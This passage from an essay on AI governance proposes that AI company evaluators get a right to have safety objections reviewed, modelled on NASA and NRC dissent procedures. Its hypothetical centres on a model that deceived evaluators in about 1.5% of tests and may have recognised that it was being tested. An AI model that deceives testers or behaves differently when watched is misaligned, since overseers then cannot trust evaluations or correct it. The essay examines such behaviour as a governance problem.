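Experts can still be overruled under these arrangements. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned a part of the fuel tank that could shed foam. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their arguments and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor didn't press the matter further because they thought the crew could return safely, and astronauts on a damaged shuttle could have sheltered at the International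 Space Station. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew that his experts objected and why, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch.

### Should an objection put the decision on hold?

An AI company could give the evaluator a stronger right than either agency does by automatically keeping a model out of service while somebody reviews her objection. NASA has a weaker version of this rule in NPR 7120.5, its main directive on managing space projects. The parties should, whenever possible, resolve a disagreement before anyone acts on the decision. The manager can go ahead in the meantime but must inform the next level of management and of the technical authority.

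The NRC can manage without a hold more easily than an AI company could, because many of its decisions affect a reactor for decades. An employee who wins after ten months may still improve safety for years. But an AI company might replace the returned model before a panel finishes its report.

A hold is also less disruptive when the company has already withdrawn the model. Customers and staff have been managing without it, so a hold only prolongs the interruption. If the company restores the model and the evaluator then wins, the company has to interrupt their work again.

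Reviewers could learn something useful in two weeks. If they repeated the evaluator's tests 1,000 times and found 15 deceptions, the measured rate would still be 1.5%, but the plausible range for the true rate would narrow from 0.3–4.3% to about 0.8–2.5%. They could also read the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the tests, and compare the tests with the work the model is about to do. Somebody with authority would still have to decide whether 1.5% is acceptable.

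The hold would need an end date, because otherwise an unconvinced evaluator could keep the model out of service indefinitely. A company could let the hold lapse after ten working days unless the board extends it. The company could also let the chief executive end the hold early in an emergency, on the condition that the chief executive tells the directors why.

### Who should review it?

The NRC's panel is fairly independent, but the head of the office whose position the employee is challenging normally decides the case. Someone more senior considers it only if the employee appeals. NASA's technical authorities have their own chain of command, which joins the project managers' chain at the Administrator.

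This is harder to arrange at an AI company if the chief executive approved the model's return, because every other employee ultimately works for him. Colleagues could still examine the evidence, but they should send their report to somebody he can't dismiss. At OpenAI, that could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic, a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

How the company picks the reviewers also matters, as Palo Verde showed. The evaluator and the executive could each name one member of a three-person panel, and the directors could choose the third from outside the company. The directors could also borrow a rule from the US drug regulator's evaluation centre, where, according to Harrison, an official who goes against the recommendation must write a memo explaining why. A chief executive who had to write such a memo to the board would probably consider how it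 would read after an accident.

### What doesn't carry over to AI companies

The NRC and NASA can often compare a decision with an established engineering limit. The Palo Verde panel had the 14-day guidance, and its members still disagreed. Tests of how a model tends to behave have no comparable standard, so competent reviewers could disagree about how serious the three deceptions reported by the evaluator are.

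A panel would do better with narrower questions, such as whether the evaluator designed her tests well, whether the company's safety documents describe the results accurately, and whether the executive saw them before he decided. It could answer these even if its members disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

The two agencies are also public bodies. The NRC makes no profit from approving a reactor, and the public can request its records under freedom of information law. An AI company would conduct its review in private and lose sales during a hold. Private companies may also prefer a narrower process. An earlier study for the NRC looked at the drug company Pfizer, and Harrison notes that Pfizer's arrangements focus on compliance. An evaluator who disagrees with a lawful decision might get little help from such a system.

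But public bodies also face pressure to hurry. NASA had a launch schedule, and Thiokol was a private company with a customer to please. An AI company under commercial pressure is less likely to grant a right of dissent, but its staff need that right more, because the executive who approves the model may be judged on the revenue it earns.

### Proposals for AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted parts of such a system. Anthropic requires that staff criticism of a Risk Report reach the board and the Trust. Like the State Department's channel, this rule informs the people at the top without giving the critic a ruling. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns but doesn't have to decide whether the objector is right. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter also asked for ways to raise risks, but not for a right to a ruling on them.

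In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the leading AI developers set up internal audit teams independent of senior management that report to the board. Schuett argued that these teams could find weaknesses in a company's risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The proposal falls short of a right of dissent because auditors would not have to rule on each objection, but an audit team could provide the independent reviewer that such a right needs. Schuett acknowledged that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they are good at spotting problems.

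AI company leaders would probably worry most about deadlock. OpenAI already lets its leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group to avoid delays, and it could object to a hold for the same reason. A short time limit would largely solve this problem, because the company would get a decision even if the reviewers disagreed.

Overuse is harder to predict. The NRC accepts objections on a very wide range of subjects and receives only a few a year, but filing one doesn't stop anything. If an objection could delay a valuable product, some employees might use it as leverage in other disputes. Colleagues whose bonuses depended on the product might also punish people who objected honestly. NASA's three conditions would discourage trivial objections, and a company could reserve the hold for models it had withdrawn for crossing a behavioural red line. But if AI staff are as wary as the NRC's, the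 more common problem will be evaluators who have good evidence and decide not to file.
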